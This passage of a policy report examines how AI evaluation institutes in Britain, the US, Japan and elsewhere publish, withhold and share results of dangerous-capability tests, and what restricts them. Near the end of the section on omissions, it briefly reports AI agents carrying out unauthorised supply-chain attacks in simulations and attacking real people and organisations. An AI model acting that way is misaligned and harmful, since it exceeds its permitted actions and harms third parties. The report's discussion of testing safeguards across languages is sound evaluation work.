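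Secrecy also keeps information from people who need it for defence. Hickok expects that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure won't know what the classified tests find, and that developers without clearances may not either. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems makes those systems a target. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a secret framework does not reassure allies, and Hickok doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. They have reason not to, because the NSA spies on foreign networks and can benefit from flaws that its allies would want fixed.

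Classification also deprives evaluators of a common baseline, a less obvious loss but perhaps a worse one for them. Suppose AISI decides that Heron is dangerously good at hacking and the NSA decides that it falls below the threshold. If both had published their tests, anyone could see whether AISI used harder tasks, did better elicitation or set a lower threshold. If one test is classified, the disagreement can't be resolved in public, and Heron's maker can cite whichever verdict it prefers.

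Some allies could still get the classified results. The NSA has long shared intelligence with its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and the first three also belong to the International Network. The results might reach those countries' spy agencies but not their AI institutes. Japan, Kenya and the network's other members would depend on case-by-case decisions.

On balance, secrecy is easy to defend for tasks that draw on intelligence and for unfixed flaws. It is much harder to defend for conclusions about a model already on sale, and there is hardly any case for it when anyone can download the model. The June instruction to CAISI did not distinguish between these cases.

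Congress may still move the work out of the NSA. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models. The strongest of them, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators work inside the companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

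## What do the AI institutes publish, and what do they withhold?

The June 2026 pause on CAISI's public reports was partial. CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July, one of them with AISI, and a third in September. Foreign evaluators can read these reports, and similar ones from Britain and Japan, without asking for permission. The reports usually give the model's name, its scores and an outline of the test, and some include the tasks.

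### Hacking tests

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a fairly typical British report. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

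Three successes in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%, so the average number of steps is a better basis for comparing models. AISI published both the success count and the average, along with its limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. But the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

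The post does not include the simulated machines, the prompts or any full transcripts, and AISI does not say why. A separate paper describes the 32-step attack in more detail. A Canadian engineer could probably build a similar test from that paper, but its scores would not be directly comparable with AISI's.

CAISI has been more open with its hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) takes both of its main measures of hacking ability from public benchmarks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CTF-Archive is CAISI's own selection of 285 capture-the-flag challenges from an Arizona State University platform. Evaluators abroad can therefore repeat these tests, and Japan's institute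 has repeated some of them.

### Japan's corrected score

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and published its results on 30 October. The first attempt went badly wrong, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while GLM-5.2 had averaged 2.80.

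The evaluators checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it wrote there received no credit. They changed two settings that controlled whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and a third that explicitly told it to use its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22.

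If the institute had published only its first score, Japanese companies might have concluded that the new model was worse at hacking than the old one. The three settings multiplied GLM-5.3's score by nearly 14, though the institute couldn't tell which of them mattered most. They are hardly secret, since anyone who runs the model competently will probably find them.

Details like these also help readers reconcile results from different countries. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points for GLM-5.3, and CAISI reported about 9.8. CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one, which may explain much of the difference between their results. The two institutes nearly agree on GLM-5.2, with a corrected Japanese score of 21.0% of the available points and a CAISI score of 21.4%.

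CAISI lists its agent software, token budgets, model settings and the types of chip it used. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The first Japanese result shows why that check is worthwhile.

### Biology and chemistry

CAISI disclosed much less about biology in the same report. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but its two-sentence description of the question set gives neither the number of questions nor their topics. CAISI also keeps its matching set of malicious hacking requests private, but it does disclose that the set contains 30 requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading common defences.

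The biology test measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. A foreign health ministry would probably care more about correctness, since a wrong protocol is little use to a terrorist. CAISI may not have measured correctness for GLM-5.2. But it has advertised for cleared biologists to run such tests, so it may have results that stay inside the government.

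British officials publish some biological work. On 26 October 2026 AISI released two studies. In one, AISI found that developers can make open-weight protein models safer by filtering the training data, but that further training may undo the effect. In the other, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to a tool may give little protection once its designers have described it in a paper.

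Both studies are about how well safeguards work, and such findings are easier to publish than a ranking of chatbots by how much they would help someone make a weapon. AISI can also publish trends across many models, which lets it warn governments about a growing danger without telling criminals which product to use. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations to describe where AI development was heading.

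The American centre also publishes through a private partner. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on 28 October. It is the first product of a partnership with the centre that began in February 2025, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem has 600 realistic questions, on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules, whose answers could be used for good or harm.

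Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often identified a question as one that might be dangerous and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

Scale withheld the test data so that models could not learn it in training. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, did not mention chemical weapons as a reason. Scale wants to know how much a model helps a novice, and accuracy measures that only indirectly. The best model got a third of its answers wrong, and a novice might not notice which ones.

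### Does the subject decide what stays secret?

The institutes tend to give away software, publish hacking scores and withhold biological tasks. The table shows how closely these publications fit that pattern.

| Product | Hacking | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| General testing software | Open | Open, since the same tools work for both |
| Scores | Usually public, with models named | CAISI shows how often named models answer; Scale gives overall accuracy |
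| Task descriptions | Often detailed | Two sentences from CAISI; general topics for DualChem |
| Task sets | ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public; CAISI's malicious requests are private | CAISI's and Scale's are private |
| Elicitation details | Token budgets, agent software and settings | Few |
| Research on safeguards | Public | Public |

The institutes withhold more about their biology evaluations than about their hacking evaluations, especially the descriptions of tasks. But the danger of a subject does not explain every decision. CAISI publishes its set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges and keeps PortBench private, even though PortBench only tests whether a model can rewrite ordinary programs in another programming language.

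CAISI's (2026) May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why PortBench is kept private. The model looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's tests. These included PortBench and a reasoning test that DeepSeek could not simply download. On PortBench, the model scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Private tests can therefore reveal when a developer's published scores are flattering.

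Foreign readers have to trust CAISI about the private tests, but they can check some of the others. On the public CTF-Archive tasks, DeepSeek's model scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI also says it chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that the tests were picked to embarrass DeepSeek.

General testing software is easier to share because it contains neither dangerous answers nor tasks for a model to memorise. AISI released Inspect in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. It has since added tools for isolating AI agents from other computers, for reading the agents' transcripts, and for ending a test once the estimate is precise enough (optstop). In June 2026 it began releasing parts of the engineering systems behind its own evaluations.

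CAISI uses Inspect too. It ran its agent tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's built-in agent, and rebuilt ExploitBench to work with Inspect. An American government centre therefore depends on British code, which it can use without negotiating an agreement. This is probably the most successful example of international sharing so far, though using Inspect doesn't in itself give a foreign institute access to AISI's private tasks.

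### Chinese and American models

CAISI has published far more reports about Chinese models than about American ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It then reported on Kimi K2 Thinking in December, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

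The most recent report on NIST's list of updates that is mainly about an American model dates from the time of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The list omits the Kimi K2 report, so it may also omit a later report on an American model. Still, six reports on Chinese developers in a year, with none listed on an American developer, is a striking imbalance.

CAISI has nonetheless published many scores for American models, because it uses them for comparison. Its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows that Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 earned 21%. CAISI tested the American models in versions the public can't use, with their outer safeguards switched off. The report therefore showed how well Mythos Preview could hack without those safeguards, and it was public a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop reporting.

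UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later in July, and its text is vaguer about the American models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The "most cyber-capable" models, which the text doesn't name, succeeded in 20 on average. That average is little help to a foreign institute that wants to check its own score for a particular model.

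Reports on Chinese models also cover matters that have little to do with dangerous abilities. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, and noted that few people had downloaded the model. The GLM-5.2 report gives Z.ai's revenue and stock market value. These facts may interest American businesses choosing a supplier, but they make the reports look partly like contributions to commercial competition.

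The imbalance is partly practical, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's consent. But OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is just as easy to download, and CAISI used it only for comparison in the Kimi K2 report. Politics probably matters more. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and publish the results as appropriate, and Budd praised CAISI for comparing Chinese models with American ones "in a public fashion".

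The scores look fair. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion with its narrower hacking tasks. CAISI also gave GLM-5.3 a higher score than Japanese evaluators did, which would be surprising if it wanted to make Chinese models look weak. The bias is in the choice of models to report on, and foreign governments can still use the scores.

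### Before and after launch

Institutes often test models before launch but usually publish the results afterwards. In 2024 the British and American institutes published two joint pre-deployment evaluations. The evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about four weeks after the model's release, and the one of OpenAI's o1 came out about two weeks after.

An institute can publish results for a model that is not on general sale. AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview in the month that Anthropic announced it, although only selected organisations could use the model. Once a company has announced a model, a report no longer reveals that it exists, and the company may even welcome official confirmation of how capable it is. That could explain why AISI was free to publish alarming scores.

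Evaluation results can be more useful when they are published at the right time. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits. This could have given defenders up to four days' warning before attackers could run the model on their own computers. A fuller report a month later would probably have been less useful to defenders.

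These examples can't show how much institutes leave unpublished about models that companies never release. A company might abandon a model because a test went badly, and other developers would benefit from knowing why. But the public may never learn that the model or the test existed.

### Who decided to leave it out?

The reports seldom explain their omissions, so readers have to infer whether an institute withheld something for security or because a developer insisted. The reason is easier to infer when the model is open-weight. Z.ai had no access agreement through which to demand cuts to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, yet CAISI still left out full transcripts and its biology questions. AISI also published no full transcripts or private tasks from its test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it would probably have withheld them whatever Anthropic wanted, because evaluators have their own reasons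 for doing so.

A developer's influence is more likely to affect which subjects a report covers. AISI's post on Mythos Preview covers only hacking ability, not biology or how well the model's safeguards hold. AISI may have tested these areas and agreed to keep the results private, or it may have reported on them only to the government.

Developers don't seem able to suppress every embarrassing result. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests acted against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack.

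Institutes could give a reason for each important omission, as METR does when it tells readers that a company has removed evidence. A short label such as "dangerous detail", "private test" or "developer's request" would reveal very little to an attacker. A foreign institute would know from the label whether to ask the evaluator or the developer for the missing material, or to build its own test.

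The Kimi K3 assessment gives a partial explanation of this kind. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't say what those specifics were, so readers can't tell whether Moonshot restricted the testing or the servers were unsuitable.

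## How do allied institutes share with one another?

An institute can give an ally a task set or transcript that it leaves out of its public report. Allied institutes share such material mainly through the International Network, agreements between two governments, staff exchanges, and joint tests of the same model. The Network includes the most countries but handles the least sensitive material. Only Britain and the United States took part in the joint tests of unreleased models in 2024.

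### The International Network

Ten governments launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they agreed to work together on research, testing and common ways of interpreting tests, and to help other countries take part. Their joint work "may include" sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate", so no member is obliged to share anything.

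The United States kept its most sensitive testing separate from the start. At the launch, it also announced a taskforce of experts from American agencies, such as the NSA and the Energy Department, to cover nuclear, biological and hacking risks to national security, according to NIST's fact sheet on the event.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and committed to the science of measurement, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. But the British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, and the narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. The narrower purpose also suits a group of ten governments,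 because they can agree on how to report a margin of error without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

In February 2026, the members published a list of points they agreed on. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, what evaluators should share and what they should withhold was still an open question.

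The Network's first best-practice document followed in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, advises outside evaluators on running existing tests that a program or another model can mark. It recommends that they adjust their prompts on one set of tasks, typically 70–80% of the total, and calculate the reported score on tasks they haven't looked at. It also recommends keeping full logs, recording whether the model's safeguards were on, and comparing early results with the developer's published scores to check for faults.

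Splitting a small test leaves too few tasks for a precise final score. An institute with only 40 tasks would have 8 to 12 left for that score, and a model that solved 6 out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 31% to 83%. NAAIMES calls its percentages for splitting the tasks a rule of thumb.

The document leaves out most of what makes dangerous-capability testing difficult. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human, tests that need expert judgement, writing new tests, or interpreting the results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, like the one for Heron, although many of the practices it describes would apply to them. The AI Security Institute says members plan to work on agents next.

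### Three joint exercises

The Network's members have also tested models together, mainly to learn how to do it.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Britain, with some repeat runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in 10 languages; hacking |
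| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking | Unnamed | AI agents in 9 languages; hacking |

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same maths questions and got different scores. Singapore reported 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and output logs and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

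The reading test produced a larger gap, though this time nobody had made a mistake. The American institute spent longer on its prompts and told the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The Singaporean and British institutes gave it basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3. If a country had set a warning threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test. The institutes could explain these gaps only because they had access to one another's prompts and logs, so there is a good case for sharing those as well as scores.

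In the second exercise, the institutes pooled their language skills. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to get around safeguards. Singapore ran all the prompts, and native speakers in each institute checked the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. On average, people judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's.

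A third model, which also marked the answers, disagreed with the human markers on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. National law also complicated the marking. The Canadians pointed out that *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe its copyright did not work there.

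This exercise also included the clearest case of members sharing something that wasn't public. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that France supplied an internal set of hacking tests and Britain ran them on Mistral Large, collecting about 130,000 samples. Japan and South Korea translated hacking tests into their own languages. The American institute contributed advice and analysis.

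The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, such as a request to find a fake passport. One model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in 23%. The Canadian reviewers concluded that both models sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English only because they were worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

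For the hacking strand, Britain, the EU and Australia agreed on a common set-up and then each changed different settings. Rewording the prompt, removing a software tool or doubling the limit on text made little difference. These results don't show that elicitation is unimportant, because the changes were small, the models were weak, and one of the two test sets was too hard for them. Changing how random the output was did lower one model's score. It is unclear which model this was, because Seah and colleagues name Model E in their results and Model F in their summary.

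The work also found faults in a public test set that evaluators might otherwise have blamed on the models. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of technical problems in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's, though a better model could probably have worked around many of these problems.

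Every model the institutes named was open-weight, so nobody needed a developer's permission to test it. None of the exercises covered chemical or biological weapons, even though the February 2025 summary lists chemistry and biology as fields where accurate testing is especially important. The exercises show that ten institutes can compare methods on mostly harmless material, but they provide little evidence about whether the institutes would share an alarming finding.

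The American institute helped lead the first exercise, but Seah and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the third. However, the hacking strand used the institute's free version of a public test set. The United States is still a member, and the July 2026 document draws heavily on American guidance.

### Agreements between two governments

An agreement between two governments can cover more sensitive material than the Network does, because each government has to trust only one other. Britain has made several such agreements. By late 2024, its institute had signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute and begun joint testing, according to AISI. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June 2026, although Germany belongs to the Network only through the EU.

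Britain's most recent agreement is with Canada. The two countries announced a partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will develop compatible security standards, hold regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and how to test them, and share lessons on making their societies more resilient. They will also improve how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

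The two governments could use those channels to discuss the classified findings that the Network can't handle. But the channels connect intelligence agencies, so a warning about Heron might never reach Canada's AI institute.

The announcement doesn't say whether Canada will see AISI's private tasks, its unpublished biology results or its findings about unreleased models. It gives no deadlines or budget, and doesn't mention the developers, whose contracts may forbid AISI from sharing what it learns from them. It is also unclear what happens if one government refuses a request. The partnership makes it easier for the institutes to request information from each other, but the announcement doesn't promise Canada any particular document.

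Staff exchanges are even less certain, since the two governments are only "exploring" them, along with coordinated evaluations. A Canadian who spent six months with AISI's hacking team would learn things that documents can't convey, such as which prompts the engineers try first and how they recognise a broken test. Nationality would be a small obstacle, because AISI's technical jobs are open to almost everyone. A bigger obstacle is that AISI limits information about each unreleased model to a list of named people. Unless the developer agreed to add the visitor to the list, the Canadian might work only on models that were already public.

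### Testing the same model before release

The British and American institutes went further in late 2024, when they tested two unreleased American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each developer their findings before the release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes these as "separate but complementary tests". Each institute used its own tasks, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

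The US institute tested hacking ability with 40 public tasks, while the UK institute used 47 tasks, including 32 it had developed privately. For both new models they tested, the institutes reached opposite conclusions about whether the model was better at hacking than the best of several older ones.

| Hacking tasks solved | New model | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, American test | 32.5% | 35% |
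| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, British test | 36% | 29% |
| o1, American test | 45% | 35% |
| o1, British test | 36% | 46% |

The British figures cover only "apprentice"-level tasks, and with so few tasks, some of these differences could be chance. The American result for o1 is less likely to be chance than it looks, because o1 solved every task that any older model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. o1 may have been better at cryptography and no better at the skills the British tested. A government that had seen only one of the tests would have been too confident about how o1 compared with older models.

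The institutes collaborated less on biology, at least in public. The Americans published scores from a public set of multiple-choice questions. The British withheld their biology findings for both models, and neither report makes clear whether the Americans saw them. Specialists at the NSA and three other agencies also helped the American institute with o1 (US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). The British may have benefited from that expertise when the two teams discussed the results, even if the specialists could not share any secrets with them.

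The cooperation outlasted the change of American administration. In 2025 both institutes tested Anthropic's misuse filters before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, each under its own agreement with the company, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. They have since written a joint paper on analysing test logs and, in July 2026, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They may also compare results on unreleased American models in private. Separate agreements let one institute test a model while the other waits, as the White House asked in September 2026.

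### A rule for what to share

Thurnherr proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the Network. They would first ask whether the information might belong to a company, then whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they should share it. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to one trusted ally. They should decide everything else case by case.

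| Thurnherr's advice | What it covers | What institutes have done |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing and risk standards, general software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute | Britain gives away Inspect; the Network publishes guidance |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed methods, results for released models | Many results are public; France shared its internal hacking tests; most private tasks stay private |
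| Withhold from the Network | Results and access before release, security incidents at AI companies, developers' secrets | Britain and the United States tested unreleased models together |

The institutes have mostly done what she advised, though they probably would have done so anyway. They often publish their results for released models, which is more than her scheme requires. Canada's institute would also share methods for defeating a model's safeguards with Network members, which evaluators probably couldn't do under her second question.

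Her scheme is least helpful where the institutes most need advice. Five of her 14 kinds of information, including detailed evaluation methods, fall in the middle group, where she leaves the decision to each country's priorities. She accepts that narrower categories would give clearer answers. For example, splitting "detailed methods" into maths prompts and virus-growing questions would settle both cases.

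The scheme also assumes that institutes are free to decide whether to share. Thurnherr considers companies mainly as partners whose trust an institute could lose, and does not ask whether an export rule, a classification marking or a White House request forbids the transfer. In 2026 those restrictions often decided the question before an institute could weigh the benefits of sharing. She did warn that the scheme would need frequent revision, partly because the British and American institutes might lose their information advantage.

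### What does a member get that the public doesn't?

Kenya's institute is a good test case because Kenya is outside the Five Eyes and has no leading AI developer. In the third exercise, the institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, contributed Kiswahili expertise and helped analyse the hacking results. Its staff could discuss borderline answers with colleagues in Singapore and London during the work. The public got the finished report months later, without most of the arguments and failed attempts from which people learn how to run a test.

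Members can also influence what gets tested. In the second exercise, the two models' safety scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, which matters to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them. American and British evaluators probably wouldn't have found this difference on their own.

There is much less evidence that membership gives an institute access to unpublished findings about dangerous abilities. The translated prompts from the second exercise and the best-practice document are free for anyone to download. France's hacking tests are an exception, but Britain ran them, and it is unclear whether every member could see the tasks. Private sharing would leave few public traces, so Kenya may have received more than outsiders can tell. But to find out how an unreleased model had scored on a biology test, Kenya would have to ask Britain or the United States,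 and the developer could object even if they were willing to answer.

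## What can evaluators share with rival states?

Kenya can ask Britain for a result that AISI hasn't published, but a Chinese institute has nobody to ask, because China isn't in the International Network and neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have a testing agreement with a Chinese body. Yet Chinese models run all over the world, and a dangerous American model could do harm in China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rivals could safely do some kinds of safety research together, but puts evaluations among the harder kinds.

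### Who tests for dangerous abilities in China?

China has no single testing centre like AISI. Its official counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025, just before an AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as China's way of joining international discussions after the International Network had left China out. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for Chinese AI governance. Its Chinese name translates as "research network", which describes it better. So far it has been more visible at international meetings than in testing models.

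Most of the technical work happens elsewhere. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, publishes reports on frontier risks such as hacking and deception. The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, has collected voluntary safety commitments from 17 developers. A standards committee called TC260 and the national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT-CC, wrote a national framework on AI risks and how to reduce them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it.

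Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* is the most regular source for foreign readers. It is a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that also runs its own tests. In May 2026 Concordia reported that Chinese and foreign models' safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices show a trend, but a foreign engineer would need the underlying scores to compare them with AISI's findings.

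### Chinese limits on sharing

China's state secrets law covers science and technology and, like the American system, has three levels of classification. Since a 2024 revision, it has also protected "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Organisations must check material for secrets before publishing it, so an evaluator at a state institute needs approval even for a harmless paper, and a cautious official has little reason to give it quickly.

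Two other sets of rules affect hacking tests. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations need a government assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Such data could include transcripts that reveal weak points in a power grid. A regulation from the same year forbids people from disclosing unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese Heron found a flaw in an American company's software, the evaluators could tell that company but not CAISSI.

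China is also extending its export controls. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export China would prohibit or restrict. The list includes 23 new AI items, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need permission to export the restricted technologies and couldn't export the prohibited ones. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ban on malicious-code technology could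 easily cover the scaffolding and prompts that help a model write exploits.

The Chinese draft is milder than the American order of June 2026 in one respect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through an API, which lets outside programs query a model on its developer's servers. Lutnick's letter treated such access as an export. Under the Chinese draft, an American evaluator could keep querying a model in Shanghai through an API without a licence.

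Chinese officials have discussed going further by making it a national security offence to leak proprietary AI technology, according to *The Silicon Curtain*, a newsletter that cites Reuters. If they did, a Chinese evaluator who described an unreleased model's weaknesses to an American at a conference might risk prison as well as a lawsuit.

### American limits on sharing with China

An American evaluator can publish a method for anyone to read, including Chinese colleagues. Sending it to them privately is harder. The ACE exception doesn't cover listed hacking items that go to China's government, and many Chinese evaluators work for state institutes. Commerce has also put some likely recipients on its Entity List, a blacklist, including Z.ai in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which tests models, in March 2025. Even EAR99 items generally need a licence to go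 to organisations on the list. An American nonprofit could send an ordinary unpublished exploit to Canada without a licence, but would need one to send it to the academy.

### Testing a rival's models without asking

Most of these problems don't arise with downloadable models, because evaluators get white-box access without having to request it. This is deeper access than foreign institutes usually get to an ally's unreleased models.

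The main drawback is timing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so evaluators who test a model later can warn defenders but can't take the model back. Staged releases help a little. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, CAISI published its assessment apparently several weeks before the weights became public. Foreign evaluators can also run a model badly, and a rival developer may not be eager to correct them.

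Access to downloadable models also favours the Americans. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, American companies keep even their older models closed, while Chinese companies appear to give away their best. Releasing models brings Chinese companies goodwill, investors and recruits, and a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many customers while training the next model. Chinese evaluators can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so testing their strongest models is much harder.

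Washington has little reason to trade test results for access to Chinese models, since it can already examine most of what it wants to see through their open weights. It would have more reason if Beijing restricted those releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce rules that vary with a model's risk, while Concordia does not expect the new export controls to end open releases.

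### Scientists, international bodies and officials

American and Chinese researchers still work together a good deal. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. Scientists also meet in "track II" talks, which involve no official negotiators. At one meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese researchers recommended work on verifying claims about AI systems. CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on evaluation and standards in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Participants can admit in private that a test failed, but American export law applies to private conversations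 too.

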